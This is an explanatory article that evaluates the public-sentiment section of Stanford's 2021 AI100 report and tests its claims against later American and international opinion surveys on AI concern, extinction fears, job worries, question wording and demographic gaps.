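# Stanford's 2021 AI100 assessment of public attitudes to AI, and what later evidence shows

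## What the 2021 report said about public attitudes to AI

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) is a long-term assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) and its effects on people and society, run from Stanford University. Every five years, a Standing Committee recruits a new panel of experts to write a report on the state of the field. The first report was published in September 2016 and the second in September 2021. A third was out by November 2026, when *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) covered it. In a few pages of the second report, the panel described how public sentiment toward AI had changed and advised experts on how to inform the public. Surveys and experiments can now test much of what the panel wrote.

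AI100 grew out of a smaller exercise in 2008–09, when Eric Horvitz, then president of the field's main scientific association, gathered AI researchers and scholars of law, philosophy and cognitive science to discuss where the technology was heading. The exercise closed with a meeting at Asilomar in California. Horvitz later founded AI100, which *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (Grosz and Stone, 2018) describes as a periodic assessment meant to last a century. Barbara Grosz was the first chair of the Standing Committee, and Peter Stone chaired the first panel. They hoped the 2016 report would start conversations about how society might shape and share the technology.

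To make the second round's report comparable with later ones, the committee drew up twelve "standing questions", numbered SQ1 to SQ12, for later panels to answer again. It also added two questions from preparatory workshops. Horvitz's reason for the standing questions, repeated in the preface to AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), was that it takes at least two points to define a line. In Stanford HAI's announcement of the report, Stone called it a template for future panels. SQ6 concerns public sentiment. The 2016 panel had no standing questions, so the 2021 report gave the first answer to SQ6. The 2021 panel still wrote about change since 2016, and had to use the 2016 report for comparison.

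Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, chaired the 2021 panel of seventeen, which began work in autumn 2020 and could not meet in person because of the pandemic. Eight members, including Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales and Craig Boutilier of Google, hold doctorates in computer science, AI or autonomous systems. The other nine include the philosopher Shannon Vallor, the psychologist Steven Sloman, the political scientist Michael Horowitz and the sociologists Ifeoma Ajunwa and Karen Levy. The preface describes the panel as insiders who build AI or study its influence for a living. That background suits most of the fourteen questions better than it suits SQ6, and none of the seventeen biographies mentions survey research.

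### The 2016 report as a baseline

AI100's first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), focused on life in a typical North American city and treated public opinion mostly as a possible obstacle. The panel wrote that the frightening portrayals of AI that dominate films and novels, and shape the popular imagination, are fictional. It found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. It warned that if society met AI with "fear and suspicion", the resulting missteps would slow AI down or drive it underground, and hinder work on making it safe. A more open mind, the panel wrote, could let AI change society for the better.

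The 2016 panel had already written at length about bias, surveillance, the concentration of wealth and job losses. It remarked that people notice job losses, especially their own, more than they notice economic gains spread thinly over everyone. So when the 2021 panel described these worries as coming to the fore, it meant that the public now shared them.

The 2016 panel also predicted that self-driving cars would be most people's first experience of AI in physical form and would strongly influence how the public saw the technology. It expected younger and older generations to perceive AI's influence on society differently, because children were growing up with voice assistants and similar technology. The panel cited no opinion poll for either prediction or for its remark about films, so the baseline is a group of experts' impression of popular culture.

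When the 2021 panel annotated the 2016 report, it wrote that AI100 was "less sanguine about open-mindedness". It explained that an attitude of building first and asking later had helped to put technology into use that harmed vulnerable people and was hard to withdraw. The panel also noted that trust, a central idea in 2016, had become much less prominent. It wanted developers to involve the people a system affects while they are still designing it, rather than treat trust as something to add once the system is finished.

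### What the panel described

AI100's *SQ6. How has public sentiment towards AI evolved* opens by reporting that attention to AI had grown. The US Congress mentioned AI-related words more than ten times as often in its 2017–18 session as in earlier sessions, and web searches for "machine learning" had roughly doubled since 2016.

The panel's central claim was that public understanding had become broader and more nuanced since the first report and was "starting to move beyond Terminator and robot overlord fears", meaning the fear of machines that escape human control and turn on people. For "many members of the public", the panel wrote, other worries were overtaking it, especially discrimination, economic inequality and the replacement or exploitation of workers. The panel also saw a great deal of discussion about surveillance, and about the part that AI and social media play in manipulation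 and disinformation. The phrase "starting to move" is so cautious that it would be hard to prove wrong, since it could be true if only a small minority had changed its mind. The stronger word "overtaking" implies that social and economic worries were gaining on the fear of losing control, and a survey that asked about both in 2016 and again in 2021 could have tested this.

The panel thought people knew more about AI's future benefits, in health and transport for instance, than about the benefits they already had. Popular culture often refers to what assistants such as Alexa can do. In the panel's view, fewer people recognise AI in dictation, translation, satellite navigation, web search or spam filters, where users don't deal with a talking assistant. People also have trouble telling which harms come from AI. Some harms come from collecting and trading personal data, and others from simple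 algorithms that nobody would call AI, so the panel warned that some concerns "may be misplaced".

According to AI100's panel, media coverage often distorts AI's potential in both directions, but it had also made the public aware of legitimate concerns about bias, lack of transparency and accountability, and automation that adds to inequality. Recent coverage had focused on the negative, though somewhat less in 2020, when journalists wrote about AI in the pandemic response and about the language model GPT-3. The panel criticized two popular storylines, the "race" between the United States and China and the battle for dominance between humans and machines. It argued that both encourage technological determinism, the false belief that technology shapes society regardless of what people choose. But it also saw growing support for the view that AI is a human responsibility. It cited Google's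 ethics teams as an example from industry, though it conceded that the company's credibility had suffered after the controversial departure of two of their leaders, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell.

The panel cited opinion surveys only when discussing differences between groups. It used an international survey by the Pew Research Center and an American one by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe. It reported that opinion in Asian countries was largely positive, while Western countries were divided and more sceptical. Men were far more positive than women. Education made a significant difference, and age and political orientation mattered less. The finding on age fits poorly with the generation gap that the 2016 panel had expected, but the 2021 panel did not remark on this.

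SQ6 also covers protest against police use of facial recognition. The movement peaked in the summer of 2020, and IBM, Amazon and Microsoft all announced some kind of pause. According to the panel's annotations, the limits on facial recognition arguably came from distrust of the police rather than of AI.

### What the panel advised

AI100's panel began its advice by criticising AI researchers for not engaging with the public as much as they needed to. It held up climate scientists as the model. They too had been reluctant to deal with journalists and policymakers, came to see that they had to, and made "huge strides" over the following decade. The panel neither defined this success nor gave a source for it. The comparison establishes that climate scientists engaged more, but not that the public became better informed or less divided. The panel acknowledged that nobody had yet identified which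 forms of engagement work, or whom they fail to reach. Its one example of a programme already under way was the American Association for the Advancement of Science's fellowship in public engagement, which Littman held in 2020–21.

The panel also said researchers should help people acquire a "useful taxonomy" of AI, so that they can tell very different tools apart. It wanted the public to stop confusing AI with other information technology, but also to avoid picturing AI as separate from the companies and platforms that decide how it develops. It said researchers should not make each breakthrough sound like "the one that changes everything", because support for AI had gone through booms and busts before and inflated expectations could cause another bust. The footnote on that history cites Wikipedia's article on the "AI winter", the name for periods when interest and funding dried up.

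The panel also asked educators to make clear that AI affects groups differently. Some face much greater risks or stand to gain much more than others, and different groups want different things from the technology. The panel called for accurate and balanced information, but said nobody should pretend that a single neutral view of AI exists.

The panel's most far-reaching recommendation, introduced with "most importantly", was that experts should move beyond educating or talking to the public and toward "participatory engagement and conversation". It said that many organisations had begun work on deliberative models of this kind, citing a single blog post. This recommendation is somewhat at odds with the earlier advice on a taxonomy and a campaign against hype, because it assumes that experts have something to learn as well as something to teach. The two approaches can be combined, but the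 panel did not explain how. The benefit it named was that the public would become more interested in democratic decisions about AI and better able to take part in them. It did not promise that either approach would make people like AI more.

### Attention, opinion and a missing footnote

Both opening figures come from AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019), part of an annual data series that began as an offshoot of AI100. The chapter is called "Public Perception", but it contains counts of documents, speeches, searches and news articles. For the tenfold rise, the compilers counted bills, committee reports and papers from Congress's research service that contained at least one AI keyword. A bill to fund AI research and a bill to ban a use of AI each add one to the total. The figure therefore shows that legislators and their staff had become busy with AI, but it doesn't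 measure whether voters liked it.

The search figure has a similar weakness and an additional one. It comes from Google Trends, which sets the busiest month at 100 and scales the others to it, and it covers the United States up to August 2019. Searches for "machine learning" began to level off around late 2017, and searches for AI fell slowly from early 2018. People searched for TensorFlow, a programming tool for building neural networks, as often as for AI, which suggests that many of those searching were students and engineers. A doubling "since 2016" is a fair reading of the curve, but the panel didn't mention the plateau that followed.

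The same chapter has figures that are closer to the panel's subject but that SQ6 does not mention. Of the AI news articles tracked worldwide over about two and a half years, 17.7% also contained a word such as "job" or "unemployment", 2.4% a word such as "bias", and 0.99% a phrase such as "killer robot" or "autonomous weapon". The last figure is weak support for the claim about fading Terminator fears, because these are crude word matches, they give one total for the whole period rather than a trend, and journalists can write about losing control of AI without using such phrases. The 2.4% also fits poorly with the panel's description of coverage "heavily focused" on bias, disinformation and deepfakes, unless the news changed a good deal after 2019.

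The panel cited no source for the Terminator claim. The only footnote in the same paragraph supports a later sentence about initiatives for "trustworthy AI" and cites European Commission guidelines. The claim also does not appear in the panel's short summary of SQ6 at the front of the report.

SQ6's 23 footnotes do not include a relevant study that Horvitz, the founder of AI100, had written with Ethan Fast. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) went through more than three million *New York Times* articles published between January 1986 and the middle of 2016. They extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots and paid three online workers to read each one. The workers rated how optimistic the paragraph was about AI and marked which hopes and concerns from a list it expressed.

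Coverage of AI grew steeply from 2009, and throughout the thirty years optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one. Some specific worries became more common, however. The share of AI articles that raised concerns about the loss of human control more than tripled from its 1980s level. Concerns about ethics and about AI's effect on work both rose sharply in the last years of the data. Fast and Horvitz attributed the ethical concern partly to the same existential fears.

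This evidence is limited because it comes from one newspaper, which the researchers offered only as a proxy for public opinion. They found just 231 mentions of losing control of AI in thirty years. A mention counted even if only one worker ticked the label, and when the researchers checked that rule on the label for military uses, about one tick in five was wrong. However, they also trained a program to recognise the same fear in comments on the discussion site Reddit from 2010 to 2015, and found a similar rise there.

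The data also end in the year SQ6's comparison starts, so they cannot refute the panel's claim. Fear of losing control might have peaked in 2016 and declined afterwards, but anyone who says so needs evidence, since it was still rising when the data end. The study also casts doubt on the idea of one worry "overtaking" another, because fears about control and fears about jobs grew together in the *Times*. The panel did have little good evidence to draw on. Fast and Horvitz noted in 2016 that opinion polls on AI were recent and that nobody had repeated them over time.

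Alternatively, the experts may have changed more than the public did. Between the two reports, the Standing Committee added more members with expertise in ethics and the social sciences, and AI100's annotators observed that the community of people able and willing to talk about AI had broadened considerably. Experts who heard more of their colleagues discuss bias and inequality could have mistaken this for growing public concern. SQ6 gives readers no way to distinguish the two.

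Most of SQ6 is description or recommendation, and the panel made very few forecasts. The table below uses "implied expectation", a term the panel did not use, for anything the panel presented as a trend or a lasting pattern. Later data can test these claims.

| Kind | What the panel wrote | Support it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Attention to AI has risen since 2016 | Counts of congressional documents; Google searches |
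| Description | People know little about the AI already in everyday tools | None |
| Description | Media coverage exaggerates in both directions but has raised legitimate concerns | None |
| Implied expectation | Social and economic worries are overtaking "Terminator" fears | None |
| Implied expectation | Asian publics are largely positive; Western ones are divided and more sceptical | Pew survey |
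| Implied expectation | Men and educated people are more positive; age and politics matter less | Pew survey; Zhang and Dafoe's survey for gender and education |
| Implied expectation | More people see AI as a human responsibility | Examples from industry |
| Recommendation | Engage the public as climate scientists have done | An analogy and one fellowship programme |
| Recommendation | Teach a usable taxonomy of AI | None |
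| Recommendation | Avoid hype | Wikipedia's article on the "AI winter" |
| Recommendation | Make clear that groups face different risks | None |
| Recommendation | Move from educating the public to participatory engagement | One blog post |

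## Surveys that repeat the same question over time

In November 2021, two months after the AI100 report came out, the Pew Research Center began the kind of repeated poll that had been missing in 2016, and its series is now the longest discussed here. It asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew has asked the question five more times since. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) gives the whole series, and the table adds the interview dates from the detailed results released with it. Net attitude is the percentage giving the positive answer minus the percentage giving the negative one.

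| Interview dates | More excited (%) | More concerned (%) | Equally both (%) | Net attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 18 | 37 | 45 | −19 |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 15 | 38 | 46 | −23 |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 10 | 52 | 36 | −42 |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 11 | 51 | 38 | −40 |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 10 | 50 | 38 | −40 |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 9 | 52 | 37 | −43 |

Net attitude fell by 24 points in under five years, and 19 points of that drop came in the eight months between December 2022 and August 2023.

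AI100's panel did not forecast whether people would come to like AI more or less, so the fall doesn't show that the panel was wrong. The middle column is more relevant to what the panel wrote. In 2021 "equally both" was the most common answer, which fits a public with a nuanced view of AI, although people can also choose it because they haven't thought much about AI. Since 2023 "more concerned" has been the most common answer by a wide margin.

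### Which changes are real

Any sample can differ by chance from the population it comes from, and the margin of error gives the likely size of that difference. Pew's June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults had a margin of 1.8 percentage points either way, at 95% confidence. A comparison of two waves contains the chance error of both. If the 2025 wave had a similar margin, the margin on the change between them is the square root of 1.8² + 1.8², or about 2.5 points. The rise in concern from 50% to 52% is smaller than that, so it may be due to chance alone. The three-point drop in net attitude over the same year is no clearer evidence of a real change, because net attitude combines two uncertain percentages and so has an even wider margin.

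The 14-point rise between December 2022 and August 2023, however, is more than five times what chance would plausibly produce, even with the wider 2026 margin of error applied to both surveys. This is cautious, because Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) had 11,201 respondents, more than three times as many as the 2026 wave.

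A separate problem with the 2021 wave is that its question was worded differently from later ones. The 2021 question used the term "artificial intelligence computer programs" and opened with a short definition, which said that such programs learn to do human tasks, such as recognising speech and pictures. From 2022 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence (AI)" without a definition. Speech recognition is a rather tame example, and it may have made AI sound more harmless than the bare term does. Concern barely differed between the two versions, at 37% and 38%, so either the wording made little difference or it hid a real change in the other direction. Excitement fell by three points, probably too much for chance alone, but it is impossible to tell how much of the fall came from the new wording. The big jump is not affected, because the question was the same at both ends of it. Net attitude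 still falls by 20 points when measured from December 2022 instead of 2021.

### ChatGPT and the jump in concern

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Pew began its December interviews twelve days later and found almost no rise in concern. Many people had probably not heard of the chatbot yet. By the following August, opinion had shifted. The obvious explanation is that Americans learned more about ChatGPT and its rivals over those months and disliked what they learned.

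The timing fits that reading but can't establish it. Pew did not ask the question between December and August, so the jump could have come in February or in July. In those months OpenAI also released a stronger model, GPT-4, and prominent researchers called for a pause in development and warned that AI might cause human extinction. By April 2023 Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, was polling Americans on whether to pause some kinds of AI research. People may have reacted to the products, the warnings or the news coverage of both, and the answers to one question asked twice, eight months apart, are not enough to separate these causes.

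Greater awareness of AI doesn't seem enough to explain the rise in concern. Pew found that the share of people who had heard "a lot" about AI rose by seven points, to 33%. But in December 2022 this group was less worried than people who had heard "a little": 31% of those who had heard a lot were more concerned than excited, against 39% of those who had heard a little. If people had merely moved from one group to the other and taken on its views, concern would have fallen slightly. Instead, it rose within both groups, by 16 points among those who had heard a lot and by 19 among those who had heard a little. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the people who had heard a lot by August were not all the same people as in December, and what they had heard was probably different too.

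The trend after 2023 fits poorly with any theory in which contact with AI steadily increases concern. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that many more Americans used chatbots in 2026 than in the summer of 2024, yet the overall concern figure hardly moved. Perhaps a single shock in 2023 had already worried most of the people who were going to worry.

The totals also don't show who changed their minds. Between December 2022 and August 2023, "equally both" fell ten points and "more excited" fell five, while "more concerned" rose fourteen (rounding and non-answers account for the odd point). Several different shifts could produce these totals. The simplest is that people moved from both shrinking groups to "more concerned". Alternatively, excited people may have become ambivalent while a larger number of ambivalent people became concerned, or many people may have stopped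 being mostly concerned while even more took their place. Pew draws its respondents from a standing panel, so some have probably answered more than once, and their individual answers could in principle settle this, but the published trend compares only the totals from each wave. For the same reason, a flat trend can hide opposing changes or a change in one part of the population. Pew found, for example, that concern among adults under 30 kept rising after 2023, which the flat overall trend doesn't show.

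### Other pollsters' series

Gallup and YouGov have the two series best suited to checking Pew's result, but neither has a wave from before 2023. The Stevens Institute of Technology (2023), a university in New Jersey, repeated a 2021 survey in 2023. For every possible future use of AI it asked about, adults had become less likely to expect a positive effect. Personal safety had one of the largest falls, at only five points. The direction matches Pew's, but the change is much smaller, and the two surveys can't show when between 2021 and 2023 it happened. The evidence for the size and timing of the 2023 jump therefore comes almost entirely from Pew.

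Gallup, which runs its survey with Bentley University, asks whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 40% chose "more harm" in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Gallup and Pew both found the American public about as negative in 2026 as in 2023, but Gallup found a drop and then a rise in between, while Pew found little change. Gallup's latest wave had 3,270 respondents, so an eight-point rise in one year is too large to dismiss as chance.

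The difference may arise because Pew asks about a feeling, while Gallup asks for a judgement of what AI does. A person who finds AI useful at work could easily move from "more harm" to "equal amounts" without feeling less concerned about where AI is heading. That would fit Bentley-Gallup (2025), in which 57% chose "equal amounts", but neither pollster has tested this explanation. The later swing has some support from another poll. Quinnipiac University, which polls by calling random phone numbers, asked Americans in April 2025 and March 2026 whether AI would do more good or more harm in their daily lives. It reported in the title of its release on the second poll that views had soured.

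YouGov has used two sets of answers when asking Americans what effect AI will have on society. In one set, the middle answer is that the effects will be equally positive and negative. With this set, 37% expected mostly or entirely negative effects in August 2023, and 21% expected mostly or entirely positive ones. In March 2026, YouGov (2026) found 47% and 16%, respectively. Net attitude thus fell from −16 to −31, while Pew's went from −42 to −43.

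Part of this gap may come from people who had no opinion in 2023. About 15% of YouGov's respondents chose none of its three answers that year, compared with about 10% in 2026. Pew's question has no "not sure" option, and only 1 or 2% of respondents skip it, so people who were undecided in 2023 already had to pick an answer.

YouGov's other scale has "neither positive nor negative" in the middle, and the timing of its changes is even harder to reconcile with Pew's. In December 2024, views were 35% positive and 34% negative. YouGov (2025) found 30% positive and 40% negative in March 2025. By June, YouGov (2025) found 26% positive and 47% negative, and described the growth in negative views as steady. Net attitude therefore fell 22 points in about seven months. Pew's net attitude did not change over almost the same period, from August 2024 to June 2025.

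The word "steady" fits less well once the other waves are included. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) found only 29% positive in March 2024, so the fall began from a high point in December. The positive share was back up to 36% in April 2025 in YouGov's *AI Uses* (2025), fell ten points over the next two months, and recovered to 32% that August in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It was 31% in results published in April 2026 (YouGov, 2026). YouGov was still asking about society in November 2026. Each of these waves has about 1,100 respondents and a margin of error of around four points, so the margin on a change between two waves is five or six points. Some of the changes are larger than that, so they aren't all noise, but the positive share ended up about where it started. The trend depends so much on the choice of starting wave that it should not be given much weight.

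YouGov also recruits differently from Pew and Gallup, which invite people at random. Anyone can join YouGov's panel, and the company then selects and weights respondents to resemble the adult population. If the volunteers on an opt-in panel always differ from other adults in the same way, every wave is off by the same amount and the trend is still accurate. But if the mix of volunteers changes, the trend is wrong too, and the stated margin of error doesn't account for that error.

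Both companies' series, like Pew's, show Americans were more negative than positive about AI in 2026. They differ on when the change came, and Gallup's shows no lasting change since 2023. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a literature review from an AI governance research centre, also found mixed evidence on how sentiment is changing over time.

### How much the wording matters

Roser (2026) compared five American surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, written for the website Our World in Data in November. Roser left out opt-in polls because they can mislead badly. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3%.

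The other three surveys in the comparison are from Quinnipiac, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, and Ipsos, which conducted its survey for ABC News and the Washington Post. Annenberg asked about AI's effect on the United States over the next decade, and Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 17% expected a positive effect and 42% a negative one. Neither Quinnipiac nor Ipsos offered a middle answer. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 34% expected more good and 55% more harm. Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) reports the Ipsos result as 42% good for society and 57% bad. The table compares all five surveys, using the earlier of Annenberg's two 2026 waves.

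| Survey, 2026 | What it asked about | Positive (%) | Middle (%) | Negative (%) | Net attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | Feelings about AI in daily life | 9 | 37 | 52 | −43 |
| Gallup, May | Good and harm AI does | 9 | 52 | 39 | −30 |
| Annenberg, February–March | Effect on the US over ten years | 17 | 41 (all other answers) | 42 | −25 |
| Quinnipiac, March | Good and harm in daily life | 34 | not offered | 55 | −21 |
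| Ipsos, October | Good or bad for society | 42 | not offered | 57 | −15 |

Negative answers outnumber positive ones in every row, which is Roser's main point, but the gap tends to be smaller when there is no middle answer. The positive share is between 9% and 17% where there is a middle answer and between 34% and 42% where there isn't, while the negative share varies much less. It looks as if many people who choose the middle answer would choose the positive one if they had to pick a side. That is only a guess from this table, because the five questions differ in other ways too, and someone can without contradiction be more concerned than excited about AI and still think it good for society on balance.

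YouGov's two scales allow a somewhat cleaner comparison, since the company put both to the same panel within about a month in 2026. It found 16% positive when the middle option was "equally positive and negative", and 31% when it was "neither". The positive labels also differed, and "somewhat positive" is a weaker statement than "more positive than negative". These small changes in wording nearly doubled the share of respondents who appeared optimistic. Levels from different questions therefore can't be joined into a trend, and a headline that compares one pollster's 2023 figure with another's from 2026 may reflect only a difference in the answer options.

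Answers also depend on the subject of the question. In August 2023, Pew found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in general. But 49% thought it did more to help than to hurt people looking for products and services online, while 15% thought the reverse. On keeping personal information private, 10% thought it helped more and 53% thought it hurt more. When YouGov (2026) asked Americans around the start of June 2026 how AI would affect them personally, 37% expected a positive effect and 35% a negative one. So "no matter how you ask" holds for the five surveys in the comparison but is too strong as a general rule.

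One repeated survey points firmly the other way. Just Capital (2026), a non-profit that studies what the public wants from companies, found that 70% of the public in April 2026 expected AI to be a net positive for society within five years, up from 58% in autumn 2025. Asking about the future can't by itself explain such a high figure, because Annenberg also did so and got 17%. Gallup found opinion moving in the opposite direction over much the same period. One series is weak evidence against five surveys, but it is a reason to be careful with any claim that optimism about AI has disappeared.

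Americans answer more consistently when pollsters ask about the speed of AI development. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported a survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. In late September 2026, 64% said AI was developing too quickly in the United States, 8% said too slowly, and a quarter said at about the right pace, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported 63% saying "too quickly", 2% "too slowly" and 16% not sure. In May, YouGov (2026) found 71% saying too quickly and 2% too slowly. The three surveys asked different questions, so the differences between their figures don't show a rise or a fall.

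People can also think AI is moving too fast without disliking it. If AP-NORC's 64% and Pew's 52% both describe US adults in 2026, then at least one in ten thinks AI is moving too fast but isn't more concerned than excited about it.

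## Surveys that compare fears, groups and countries

AI100's panel claimed that worries about discrimination, inequality and work were overtaking the fear of hostile machines. Only surveys that ask about particular fears, rather than general concern, can test this. None of the surveys below asked about both kinds of fear in 2016 and again in 2021, so the claim remains untested for the years it describes. The surveys do show which worries were more common around the time of the report and how some have changed since.

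### Jobs, surveillance and human survival

In a June 2018 survey cited in the panel's footnotes, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) asked 2,000 American adults about thirteen problems that AI might create. The four that people rated as most important and most likely were surveillance, fake and harmful content online, cyberattacks and threats to data privacy. Neither job losses nor losing control of AI was in the top four. Zhang and Dafoe also asked about machines that could do almost every economically relevant task better than the median human. Of the respondents, 22% expected such machines to be bad for humanity on balance, and another 12% expected them to be extremely bad, possibly to the point of human extinction.

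Pew's November 2021 survey supports the panel better, because it asked people who were more concerned than excited to explain why in their own words. According to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2023), 19% of them named the loss of jobs, 16% surveillance, hacking and digital privacy, and 12% a lack of human connection. Machines turning on people was not among the top three. These answers are a better guide to what was on people's minds than their agreement with a list of worries would be. But few people raised any single worry unprompted. The concerned group was 37% of the sample, so those who named jobs were only about 7% of all adults.

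Prompted questions give much higher figures. In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. Critics said that earlier questions in the poll might have alarmed people, so YouGov ran a second poll with 1,000 respondents. This one dropped the question about AI overtaking human intelligence, let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity, and asked about eight other threats. The result was again 46%. AI came fifth of the nine threats, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%).

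However, the second poll also asked about human extinction in general before it named any cause, and only 43% were concerned. These answers are inconsistent, since anyone who worries that nuclear weapons will end humanity also worries that humanity will end. Naming a cause evidently makes people more likely to say they are concerned, so the 46% measures how many people express concern when a pollster names the threat. Far fewer may think about it unprompted.

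The same bias should affect every wave of a repeated question, so the trend is more informative than the level. YouGov (2023) found 43% concerned about extinction from AI in November 2023. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports that the figure was down to 36% by the end of 2024. It was 37% in March 2025, and YouGov found it back at 43% in June. This recovery came after figures that could have suggested, in early 2025, that the Terminator fear was fading, as the panel had thought. Between March and June 2025, the shares who were very concerned about deepfakes, dependence on technology, the loss of human creativity and the loss of face-to-face contact also rose, each by five points.

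Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in September that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. This figure isn't directly comparable with YouGov's 43% from fifteen months earlier. Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" survival, which is much easier to agree with than YouGov's statement that it will end the human race, and it asked soon after public warnings about rogue AI agents. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from the same month, is better evidence that concern rose. It found that concern had grown from 42% to 61% among liberals since 2023 and had barely changed among conservatives, at 44%. Unless moderates became much less worried, the overall figure must have risen too.

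CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), also from September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. This is close to the fear that the public was supposed to be leaving behind. Most respondents wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it. When Quinnipiac asked its respondents to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Fear of human misuse, such as a terrorist using a chatbot, does not fit clearly into the panel's contrast between robot overlords and social or economic harm.

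Worry about jobs has grown over the same period. Pew Research Center found that 64% of Americans in 2024 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years, and 71% in 2026. Only 5% expected more jobs. Quinnipiac University recorded a steeper rise, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. But most workers don't expect to be harmed themselves, so the growing worry is mostly about other people's work or the economy as a whole. In YouGov's polls, 35% of workers in July 2023 were concerned about losing their job, hours or pay because of AI. YouGov (2026) found 36% in April 2026, when 64% of all respondents expected fewer jobs in the country.

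One poll that asked about both fears also found them about equally common. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC survey thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half gave innovation that priority.

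Other social worries are still more common than fear of extinction. In March 2026, YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned that some technology would end the human race, while 84% were concerned about technology's effects on misinformation, 83% about its effects on privacy and 76% about its effects on government surveillance. The question covered all technology, not just AI, and the comparison is uneven because it sets the worst imaginable outcome beside things that already happen every day. Still, the results fit the order of worries the panel described.

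Neither kind of fear seems to affect how most people rank political issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted around the start of June. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Almost everyone who expected extinction ranked at least two other issues higher. "Don't care" is a harsh reading, because some may think politicians can do nothing about the risk, and a voter who fears losing work to AI may well have chosen the economy.

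The panel was probably right that social harms were the more common worry in 2021. But the fear of hostile machines has not faded, and both fears have grown since 2025.

### What the panel knew about groups

The panel relied on a Pew Research Center survey for differences between groups and regions, but dated it inconsistently. It gave the year as 2020 in the text of SQ6 and the date as September 2019 in the footnote, while the link leads to a page from September 2020. Pew's *People globally offer mixed views of the impact of artificial intelligence* reports that the interviews took place in 20 places from October 2019 to March 2020, so the footnote's publication date is before the interviews began. More importantly, all the answers come from before ChatGPT, and nearly all from before the pandemic.

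Pew asked whether the development of AI had been a good or a bad thing for society. Men were significantly more positive than women in 15 of the 20 places surveyed. In the United States, 53% of men and 40% of women said it had been good. People with more education were often more positive than those with less. The largest education gap was in the Netherlands, where 61% of people with more education said it had been good, compared with 43% of those with less.

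Zhang and Dafoe found similar differences in Americans' support for developing AI. Support was 47% among men and 35% among women, and 57% among college graduates and 29% among people with a high-school education or less. Income and programming experience mattered about as much as education. These differences persisted in a regression, which estimates the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant.

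The panel summarized this evidence more loosely when it said that age and politics mattered less. Age made a significant difference in 11 of the 20 places Pew surveyed, and younger people were usually more positive. In Zhang and Dafoe's regression, younger adults and Democrats were significantly more supportive than older adults and Republicans. The panel quoted a heading from Zhang and Dafoe's report that lists wealth, education, gender and experience with technology but omits age and party.

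### How the age gap closed

Pew's later American surveys show how quickly a finding about a group can go out of date. The table gives the percentage of each age group that was more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The last column is the 65-and-over figure minus the under-30 figure.

| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 | 12 |
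| 2022 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 | 16 |
| 2023 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 | 19 |
| 2024 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 | 20 |
| 2025 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 | 9 |
| 2026 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 | 4 |

In 2021, the year the panel played down age, the age gap was 12 points, about the size of the American gender gap in Pew's earlier survey. It grew to 20 points by 2024 and then shrank to 4, which may be only sampling error, because the margin of error is wider for part of a sample than for the whole. If a fifth of Pew's 2026 respondents were under 30, the margin for that group would be about 4 points (the full sample's 1.8 × √5), and the margin on a difference between two groups of that size would be nearly 6.

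The 16-point rise among under-30s between 2024 and 2026 is much too large to be due to chance. Some of it could come from new adults replacing people who turned 30, but that would have changed only about a sixth of the group in under two years. Most of the rise must come from young people changing their minds, unless the newcomers were overwhelmingly worried.

Over the same two years, concern fell by nine points among people aged 50 to 64, which helped keep the overall trend flat. They are now the least concerned of the four age groups. Pew's summary emphasises the young, but this fall is nearly as surprising, and nobody seems to have explained it.

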